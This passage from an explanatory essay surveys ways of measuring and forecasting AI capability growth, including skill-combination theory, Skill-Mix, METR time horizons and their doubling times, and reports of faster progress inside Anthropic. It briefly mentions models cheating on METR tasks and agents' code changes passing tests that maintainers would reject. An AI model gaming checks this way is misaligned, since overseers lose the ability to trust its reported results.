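Those mistakes could all fall on passages that need a few particular skills, and nobody knows where they fall. So the researchers prove a limit that holds wherever they fall. Because nature spreads the skills over passages at random, a small set of passages can't contain far more than its share of the passages for many skills at once. In an equivalent form, their result is that at least a share 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of no more than βθ whenever

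k · θ · D > H(θ)

Here H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ), which measures how many ways there are to place the mistakes. D measures how uneven the placement is. With x = αβ, it is

D = x log(x/α) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − α))

The left side grows with k, so the limit is tighter when each passage needs more skills.

Arora and Goyal extend the argument from single skills to combinations by joining m random passages into one long passage, which counts as misunderstood if the model misunderstands any part of it. At most a share mθ of the long passages can be misunderstood. Each long passage needs mk skills, which is the same as k random groups of m skills, so the inequality holds for groups of m skills with mθ in place of θ. If a new model has 1/m of the old model's excess loss, its mθ equals the old model's θ, so it has the same guaranteed competence at groups of m skills that the old model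 had at single skills.

With eight skills per passage, the inequality gives these limits on the error rate for at least 80 percent of skills, pairs or groups of four:

| Passages misunderstood | Single skills | Pairs | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 98% | no limit |
| 10% | 31% | 56% | 98% |
| 5% | 16% | 31% | 56% |
| 2.5% | 9% | 16% | 31% |

Each time the mistakes halve, every figure moves one column to the right. These figures are worst cases. If the mistakes were spread evenly, the error rate for single skills would be the figure in the first column.

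The pace comes from a scaling law that DeepMind fitted for its Chinchilla models, in which a tenfold increase in both parameters and training text cuts excess loss roughly in half. Each such increase therefore doubles the number of skills a model can combine at a given level of competence. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times the amount of training text, so each doubling takes about a hundred times the compute.

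Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold increases, to 10 trillion tokens, the model should be equally good at most groups of eight skills. There are about 10^32 ways to pick eight skills in order, so the training text can't have contained more than a tiny fraction of them.

Of the complexity measures, this one comes closest to the ladder argument. Each rung has a numerical height, the rate follows from a law that researchers have measured, and anyone can describe the next rung before a model reaches it. But the description is only "most groups of 16 skills", and a policymaker can't tell from it whether those groups include the skills needed to plan a biological attack. Beyond that, the theory predicts only that groups containing common skills should come earlier.

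The guarantee also covers only passages like those in the training text. Real text doesn't mix skills at random (contract law rarely appears alongside sewing), so models may never learn some combinations. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as news, science and mathematics, but they cannot predict how fast the loss will fall within each. Forecasters therefore can't use the theory to tell whether models will learn to combine mathematical skills before literary ones. The theory sets only lower bounds on competence, however, so models may progress faster than it requires.

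### Testing the prediction with Skill-Mix

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) built a test that counts combined skills directly. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"), and 100 topics, such as sewing and dueling. The test picks k skills and a topic at random. The model then has to write a text on the topic that illustrates all k skills in no more than k − 1 sentences. When the researchers tried it themselves with four skills, they took more than seven minutes per question on average.

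For most models, they used 100 combinations at each value of k and had the model write three texts for each combination. GPT-4 graded the texts, and only the best of the three counted. For five of the ten models, the table gives the share of combinations that got full marks.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | | |
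| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | | |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

All these models are long out of date, but their scores can still test the theory. The three LLaMA 2 models are the most useful because they were trained on the same text, about two trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters with that much text divides excess loss by about 1.4. If the smallest model is competent at two skills, the largest should therefore be competent at about three. Yu and colleagues report that the smallest model's score drops off at two skills and the largest model's at three.

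This agreement is encouraging but loose. The formula's constants come from different models, and the 13-billion-parameter model's score also drops off at three skills, although its excess loss should be only about 10 percent lower than the smallest model's. Because the number of skills can take only a few whole-number values, many different rates would fit. The test also measures how well models write a text to order, while the theory covers only how well they answer questions about one.

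Better evidence supports the claim that models can use combinations they have never seen. Yu and colleagues estimated how often each skill and topic appears in a large public collection of web text. From this they calculated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers combined skills and a topic that had never appeared together in training.

The number of skills is only part of what makes a Skill-Mix question hard. GPT-4 scored 94 percent on questions that combine two skills. If it succeeded or failed at each skill independently, that would imply a 97 percent chance of success on each, and a score of 83 percent on questions that combine six, but GPT-4 scored 29 percent on those. Combining skills seems to be difficult in itself, and more so when there are more of them.

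Two tasks with five skills each can also differ greatly in difficulty, depending on which skills the test picks. A harsher version of the test removed 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text mentioned it by name. GPT-4's score on tasks with two skills hardly changed, but its score on tasks with five fell from 36 to 12 percent. Each change accounts for half of that drop.

A model's position can move by one or two skills depending on the grader. When the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model graded its own answers, it gave itself full marks on 40 percent of four-skill combinations, while GPT-4 gave it full marks on none. Preliminary results also suggested that finetuning on sample answers raises Skill-Mix scores somewhat, so developers could move a model up by one skill without improving it overall or lowering its loss by a matching amount.

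### Counting how often a skill helps

GPT-4's lower scores on rarer skills suggest ranking skills by how often they come up in training. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, include this idea in the theory that Baherwani and colleagues favored. In this theory, a model learns many small skills, called quanta, each of them suddenly. A quantum might be a fact or a small procedure, such as continuing a numbered list. Models learn the quanta that reduce loss most first. If all quanta reduce loss by the same amount each time they apply, models learn the ones that apply most often first.

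The researchers assume that the frequencies follow a power law. The nth most common quantum helps with a share of predictions

p(n) ∝ n^(−(α + 1))

When a model has learned the first n quanta, the loss that remains comes from all the rarer ones. Adding up their frequencies gives

excess loss ∝ n^(−α)

This is a power law, like the scaling laws that researchers observe.

The theory implies that if a model needs to see the same number of examples to learn each quantum, the amount of training text it needs is inversely proportional to the quantum's frequency. So if models learn a skill that helps with one prediction in a million after 1 billion tokens, they should learn one that helps with one in 100 million after 100 billion tokens. A forecaster can calculate this before any model has the rarer skill. Michaud and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers could forecast future capabilities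 if they could estimate how often each would help to predict the training text.

They tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to tell whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd or even, as in the puzzle Baherwani and colleagues used, but with 100 bits instead of 16. The most common subtask appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth most common. Small networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order from common to rare, while the average loss fell smoothly. Every subtask depended on exactly three bits, so the experiment shows that frequency sets the order when tasks are otherwise alike, but not what happens when a common task depends on many bits and a rare one on few.

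The results on real language were less clear. The researchers followed the loss on individual tokens through seven Pythia models of increasing size. On some tokens, loss fell abruptly at one size, but more often it fell at several sizes. This could mean that several quanta help to predict the same token, or that learning isn't divided into quanta at all. They also sorted 10,000 tokens into clusters according to which parameters of the smallest model affected the prediction. From the scaling law, they expected cluster sizes to follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with many others.

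Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also treat these discrete units, which they call quanta, as independent, though some skills may be prerequisites for others. A model would then learn two equally rare skills at different times if one had common prerequisites and the other had rare ones.

Other theories keep the idea of many small skills but change the timing. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which the time to reach the nth skill is proportional to n under some common training methods. Both models predict the same order of skills in the artificial problem, but the hundredth skill takes 630 times as long as the first in the quantization model and 100 times as long in the Domino model.

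*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) argues that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. If so, a model might have partly learned dozens of skills at once, and which one appears next would depend on what score the tester counts as passing.

A skill's frequency in training text is also hard to count. GPT-3 learned three-digit addition although almost none of the test sums appeared in its training text. Carrying a digit also helps a model predict totals in invoices and tables, which may contain no plus sign to search for. Frequencies also change when a developer adds more code to the training text, so a ranking based on last year's text may be wrong for next year's model.

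### Inferring difficulty from who passes

Item response theory, a method for designing school examinations, avoids counting anything inside the task. It estimates difficulty from a table that shows which test-takers passed which questions. In a common version, the chance that a model with ability A passes a task with difficulty d is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(A − d)))

where c sets how sharply the chance rises. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its own ability. Statistical software finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the table. Epoch AI's index of capabilities places whole benchmarks on a scale in much the same way.

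The method works well for tasks that some models pass and others fail. It gives no useful estimate for a task that no model has tried, and little more for one that every model has tried and failed. Suppose that three models have abilities of 1, 2 and 3, that c is 1, and that all three fail a new task. This result would be 82 percent likely if the task's difficulty were 5, 99.9 percent likely if it were 10, and even more likely if it were 50. The best estimate is therefore infinite for every task that all three models fail, so the method cannot rank those tasks.

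So this measure can't rank the skills a forecaster most wants to rank. Using it in a ladder argument is circular, because a task gets its place on the scale only after models have begun to pass it. Researchers can add assumptions that keep the estimate finite, but then the assumptions determine the ranking.

Difficulty estimated this way can also change even when the task stays the same. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that the results depend strongly on which models and benchmarks are included. This matters little when the test-takers are people, because human populations change slowly, but researchers have a new population of models every few months.

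### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues rate a task before any model has attempted it. They wrote 18 rubrics, each scoring a question from 0 to 5 or more on a different demand. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need. They used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

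A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, the researchers use only questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science. Adding harder questions to the test lowers a model's average score but hardly affects this estimate. The estimate also doesn't depend on how other models did.

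A forecast can compare a model's abilities with a task's demands. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task needs 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. If developers raised that ability to 4 or more, the model would have a reasonable chance of succeeding.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well the ratings predict success on individual questions. For each of 15 models, they trained a simple statistical predictor on the ratings of some questions and the model's results on them, then applied it to other questions. They compared this predictor with a language model finetuned to predict success from the wording of the question. The figures below are the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where guessing would give 0.50.

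| Questions to predict | From ratings | From wording |
|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings are most useful on unfamiliar material, which is where a forecaster needs them. But the predictions are for an existing model whose abilities the researchers had already measured. To forecast what next year's model will do, a forecaster also has to predict its abilities on 18 scales instead of one.

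Those abilities don't improve together. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models mainly had more knowledge. Models trained to reason at length did better at logic and quantities, picking out relevant information and, to the researchers' surprise, questions about other people's minds. Two companies whose models start with the same abilities may therefore see different skills emerge next if one builds a larger model and the other trains its model to reason.

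An exam question with ten simple additions, and credit only if all ten are right, is harder than a question with one. Zhou and colleagues argue that the ten additions demand no more quantitative reasoning, only more work, so they count the difference as volume in their rubrics. Ranking tasks by number of steps would put the ten additions well above a subtle problem that takes three steps.

One practical limit of the scales is their ceiling. The collection has few questions rated 5 or above, and the best models in the study, including OpenAI's o1, still passed a good share of them. Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10, but raters might then have to judge how demanding a task is without being able to do it.

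### Three rankings of the same four tasks

Human working time is one more possible measure. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, uses it for its time horizon. It is easy to understand, and anyone can measure it for a task that people can do. To see how it compares with counts of steps and skills, imagine an early model that fails at these four tasks:

| Task | Steps | Skills combined | Working time |
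|---|---|---|---|
| Write three sentences on sewing that illustrate four given skills | 3 | 4 | 7 minutes |
| Work out the change after a shopping trip described in a paragraph | 6 | 2 | 1 minute |
| Get three pairs of people across a river | 11 | 3 | 15 minutes |
| List the moves for a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi | 127 | 1 | 10 minutes |

Seven minutes is roughly how long the Skill-Mix researchers took, and the other times are guesses. In the sewing task, each sentence counts as a step. The shopping task combines reading with arithmetic and takes five additions and a subtraction. The river crossing involves keeping track of who is where, applying the rule and looking ahead, while the Tower of Hanoi only requires applying one rule repeatedly.

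If models learn less complex tasks first, the lowest task in each ranking should come next. That is the writing task if we rank by steps, the shopping problem if we rank by working time, and the Tower of Hanoi, which comes last by steps, if we rank by skills combined. The model has failed every task on the list, so all three rankings fit its record equally well.

Small changes in what we count also matter. If we count each discarded draft of a sentence as a step, the writing task may easily take more than six steps, and the shopping problem comes next by steps as well as by time. If we count remembering the disks' positions as a separate skill, the Tower of Hanoi ties with the shopping problem.

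Ranking the tasks with the quantization model would require a count of how often each skill helps to predict the training text, and nobody has made one. Item response theory can't rank the tasks if no other model has passed any of them. The rubrics of Zhou and colleagues would rate how much each task demands of each ability, so the next skill would depend on which ability the developer improved. If the developer trained the model in step-by-step reasoning, the next skill might be the river crossing, the only task that none of the other three rankings puts next.

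## Has the rate of gain been steady enough to extrapolate?

Working time is the complexity measure with the longest record. METR has used it to plot models from GPT-2 in 2019 to those of 2026 on one graph, and many forecasts simply extend the trend line. These forecasts rely on the third premise of the ladder argument, that models will keep climbing at the same rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

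METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours, and a program checks the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization gets from these tasks to a horizon:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded.
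2. The model attempts each task six times, using a scaffold. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits an S-curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's 50 percent horizon.

The curve has the form

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β · log₂(h / t)

where P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put that model's horizon at 289 minutes for 50 percent success and 27 minutes for 80 percent. These two figures imply a β of about 0.41, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The model has an even chance on a task of 289 minutes and a 40 percent chance on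 one of 578.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people. METR also leaves out work that splits easily into independent parts. It counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task.

The human times are rough. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and reports that about four people typically attempted each of the 228 tasks. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had too few valid times and used an expert's value instead. METR also says its testers know as little about each task as a new hire would, so someone already familiar with the project would probably be faster.

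### How the Epoch index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's version of the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, works much like item response theory, but estimates a difficulty for each benchmark instead of each task. It does not use data on how long tasks take humans.

The index can compare two models that haven't taken all the same tests. If an old model took tests A and B, and a new one took B and C, their results on B connect them. Epoch AI can therefore keep adding harder benchmarks when models reach the top of the old ones. The disadvantage, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, is that the index's units have no meaning outside the index, unlike the hours used to measure a time horizon.

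Epoch AI's data up to September 2026 show the best score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months.

METR's own trend is similar. METR published a new version of its time horizon graph on November 20, 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the old graph. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives 3.6 months for the new one, citing the news site The Information. The index and the time horizon aren't independent evidence of a steady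 rate, because the rule that connects them comes from models that have both an index score and a time horizon.

### How the choice of period changes the forecast

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR repeated the analysis with more tasks and estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The doubling time was 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024.

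Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is 31 times 320 minutes, or almost exactly five doublings, so

date = November 2025 + 5 × doubling time

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Horizon forecast for September 2026 | Date of 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 15 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours | September 2027 |
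| 2024 | 89 days | 48 hours | February 2027 |

All three dates come from the same graph, yet the last two differ by seven months and the first and last by seventeen. The forecaster has to decide whether the years before 2024 are still a guide to the present, and fitting a better curve can't settle that.

These figures predate March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake that had made its estimates for recent models up to 20 percent too high. If the starting point was 256 minutes instead of 320, the horizon needs an extra third of a doubling to reach 167 hours, which delays the forecasts by one to two months. The correction therefore affects the forecasts much less than the choice of period does.

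Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, the third column's figure for the trend since 2024 is the closest, and its figure for the trend since 2019 is far too low. This comparison is approximate because the reported figure is second-hand and comes from METR's new set of tasks. If the forecasts restart from 40 hours in September 2026, the three doubling times put the 167-hour horizon in October 2027, at the end of May 2027 and in March 2027. The earliest and latest dates are now seven months apart instead of seventeen, mainly because fewer doublings remain.

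Some forecasters expected the fast period to be short. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task) took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. A company can multiply a small expense many times over, but not one that already takes up much of its budget. A doubling time of 3.6 months equals tenfold growth a year, so Faisal's figure implies that the slowdown had not begun by November 2026.

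### Whether every doubling is the same size

A steady doubling time is useful for forecasting only if each doubling requires a similar improvement in the model. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and comparing it with the time humans take. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of that time over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs only a small improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones, but a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though METR's graph shows both as the same tenfold gain.

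When the researchers allowed for this flat stretch, they could predict success on unseen tasks somewhat better. Their horizon estimates for several models differed substantially from METR's, and some fell outside METR's 95 percent intervals. The affected models had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes, so a trend that starts with GPT-4 in 2023 starts where the estimates are least certain.

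Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. They estimated each model's general ability without converting it into minutes, then rescaled the estimates to fit METR's graph. The two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's line may therefore track models' ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

The labels matter for a forecast of 167 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and its longest task took about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising with working time in the same way beyond that range. If a month-long task is hardly more difficult than a week-long one, the horizon could jump from one to the other with little improvement in ability. If it is much more difficult, the horizon could stall while ability keeps rising at its usual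 pace.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's curves in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a model has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does:

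P(t) = 2^(−t / h)

This is the p^L formula with minutes in place of steps. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon for every model.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon at 289 minutes. From that, the constant-failure model predicts an 80 percent horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27. On 27-minute tasks, the constant-failure model predicts that Opus 4.5 would fail 6 percent of the time, while METR's curve gives 20 percent. Part of this difference may be noise, because METR's interval for the 50 percent horizon extended beyond 20 hours, which METR attributed to having too little data. But for the constant-failure model to match the 27-minute figure, the 50 percent horizon would have to be only 84 minutes.

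A likelier explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in how risky each minute is. A hypothetical model with a half-life of 32 minutes on 45 percent of tasks and 40 hours on the rest would succeed on 80 percent of 27-minute tasks and 51 percent of 289-minute ones, nearly matching METR's curve for Opus 4.5. The half-lives and the 45 percent share were invented to fit that curve, but repeated attempts at METR's tasks also suggest large differences between tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if a model's chance of success depended only on a task's length, its attempts at a given task would all succeed or all fail about 60 percent of the time. They actually did so 83 percent of the time.

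Forecasters who care about reliable skills need to allow for the gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons. For Opus 4.5, these are 289 and 27 minutes, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If both horizons keep doubling every 89 days, models would reach 80 percent success on tasks of a given length about ten months after models first reached 50 percent. At 196 days per doubling, the wait would be 22 months.

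### Forecasts that missed

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a flattening curve at least as well as an exponential one. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the newest released in November 2025. Growth on this curve was fastest on June 6, 2025, and slowed after that.

Such a curve is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the point of fastest growth. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at about 110 minutes, and that of GPT-5, from August, at 137. The fitted curve was typically within about 5 minutes of the measured horizons, so its ceiling must have been around four hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models, at nearly five hours. On February 20, 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude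 Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts this forecast first in a list of predictions that growth was about to level off. The list also includes years of official forecasts for solar power.

The curve fitted well partly because Ge and colleagues measured its errors in minutes. A 10 percent error on a model with a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the squared error. Estimating GPT-2's horizon at two minutes, when it is really a few seconds, adds only about 4. The fit therefore depended almost entirely on the last few models. METR measures errors on a logarithmic scale, where being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. It also objects that when all the data lie on the rising part of an S-curve, tiny changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

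The paper's second model treats a language model's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the basic language model and the other from training it to reason at length. Each ability follows an S-curve. The fitted curve for basic ability passed its steepest point in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning was projected to do so in June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattened. If Faisal's figures are right, actual horizons had not flattened by November.

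Ge and colleagues said they were only showing how fragile the exponential forecast was, not offering a rigorous one of their own. Their explanation of the past may still be right. Epoch AI compared how well different curves predicted data not used to fit them, and it attributes the acceleration it found to reasoning models. If rapid growth depends on new techniques replacing old ones, it will continue only as long as researchers find the next technique in time, and a graph of past horizons doesn't show when they will.

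A forecast that assumes steady exponential growth can also be too low. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It later revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the revised trend.

At least one forecast from an index has been too high. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index to predict that METR would find an 80 percent horizon of about 6 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam gives METR's later figure as 4 hours, so Todd's prediction was too high by a little more than half a doubling, or about two months of progress at recent rates. Todd also predicted a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, but METR's tasks could not measure a horizon that long.

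Astral Codex Ten suggests a default for people who don't trust any account of what drives the trend. If we see a trend at a random moment in its life, the chance that it lasts at least s more years after t years is

t / (t + s)

The trend in AI had lasted about seven years, counting from 2019, so the chance that it would end within two more years was 2/9, or 22 percent. But the result of this rule also depends on the period chosen. The faster trend began in 2024 and was almost three years old by November 2026, which gives it about a 40 percent chance of ending within two years.

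### Faster progress inside Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published an investigation of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, including unreleased ones, which outsiders normally don't see. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with the company's data from August 12 to October 29. According to METR's account, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, the evidence included benchmark scores, training compute and about 15 interviews with staff.

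Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment was similar but less certain. It thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speed-up. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that researchers' use of AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If so, the rate of progress depends partly on how capable AI already is, and a forecast that assumes a constant doubling time will underestimate future progress. Naam mentions a competing explanation by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs can account for much of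 the acceleration. Naam also thinks that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with other companies.

The size of the speed-up depends on where the analyst divides the record. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about Claude Mythos Preview, gives two estimates that Anthropic made earlier in 2026. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The larger factor was based on a gain of about 8 points over two months. METR's later estimate covers a year and includes newer unreleased models, so it depends less on any single release.

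METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, because the employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

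Forecasters would benefit most from knowing whether anything is about to slow progress. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would do so within 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view of these limits had changed several times during the investigation. Readers can't check its reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for such work, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so its judgment is still some evidence, though weaker than data that others can reanalyze, as Nguyen and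 Fithian did with METR's horizons.

### Shorter horizons in companies' own work

Naam argues that METR's horizon badly overstates what models can do in real jobs. He uses success rates that Google and OpenAI published for tasks their own researchers gave to AI agents. He finds that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's graph are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

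OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for longer tasks. From March to October 2026, agents went from completing 23 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours to completing 46 percent. On tasks of four to eight hours, they went from 13 to 35 percent. A rough horizon for each month comes from drawing METR's kind of curve through these two points, with each range represented by its middle value on a logarithmic scale:

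| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon is far shorter than a work week, but it doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80 percent horizon hardly grew. The 80 percent figures are much less certain because they lie far below the two ranges, although the October figure happens to match Naam's. They also fit his observation that reliable performance at OpenAI improved much more slowly than forecasts predicted. The trend could therefore seem to have held at 50 percent success but not at 80 percent.

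METR's horizons are longer for several reasons. Its tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic check, while real work often depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. A researcher who has that knowledge may also finish much faster than METR's testers, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside the company. Naam estimates this effect at up to a factor of ten, which would explain much but not all of the gap.

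Automatic checks can also accept work that people wouldn't. METR's *Notes* summarizes a study of code changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. In its November update, METR added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to assess, and the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

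Reinforcement learning may help explain the difference. It works best when a program can check each attempt, as in mathematics and coding, and is harder to use when success is hard to define or takes months to show, as with choosing a research direction. The time horizon measured on checkable tasks may therefore keep doubling while judgment improves at a different rate, which nobody has measured for long.

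### Tasks of the same length

A correct forecast of the horizon is not enough to predict which tasks a model will be able to do. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing the exact horizon and a task's length would not have been enough to predict which of these groups the task was in.

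Performance varies widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, but at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a 40-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of minutes in another field.

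A trend in one field cannot show when progress will start in another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example. In 2013, someone with a graph of speech recognition scores might have predicted the 2015 scores quite well, but nothing on that graph would have suggested that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

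## Do models learn skills in order, or do they skip steps?

Neither speech recognition nor reading comprehension is a step toward the other. When one skill is a step toward another, a forecaster has more to go on. The ladder argument assumes that models take every such step and never skip a rung. But "skipping" can mean four different things:

- **A composite skill appears before one of its components.** For example, a model can translate a word and write the result in capitals, but fails a test of capitals alone.
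- **A model passes a task that people find hard while failing one that they find easy.**
- **An intermediate stage falls between two tests.** The stage occurs, but nobody tests a model while it lasts.
- **A model reaches the answer by a route that doesn't need the supposed step.**

A model may appear to skip a stage because the stage fell between two tests, in which case more frequent testing would have revealed it. If the model instead took another route, the forecaster's expected sequence included a step that models didn't need, and the sequence should be revised.

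### Following 91 tasks through training

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (April 2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues tested what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which holds that models learn skills in a stable order, with components before composites, although nobody arranges the training text that way. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. In one composite, the model gets "run" and has to answer "RUNNING", which means forming the "-ing" word and then capitalizing it. Because the researchers built the composites, they knew which simple tasks each one was supposed to need.

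The researchers used public models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, whose developers had saved copies during training. They tested about 20 copies of each model, all saved within the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a skill as present from the first copy that scored above 80 percent, and gave credit only for exact answers.

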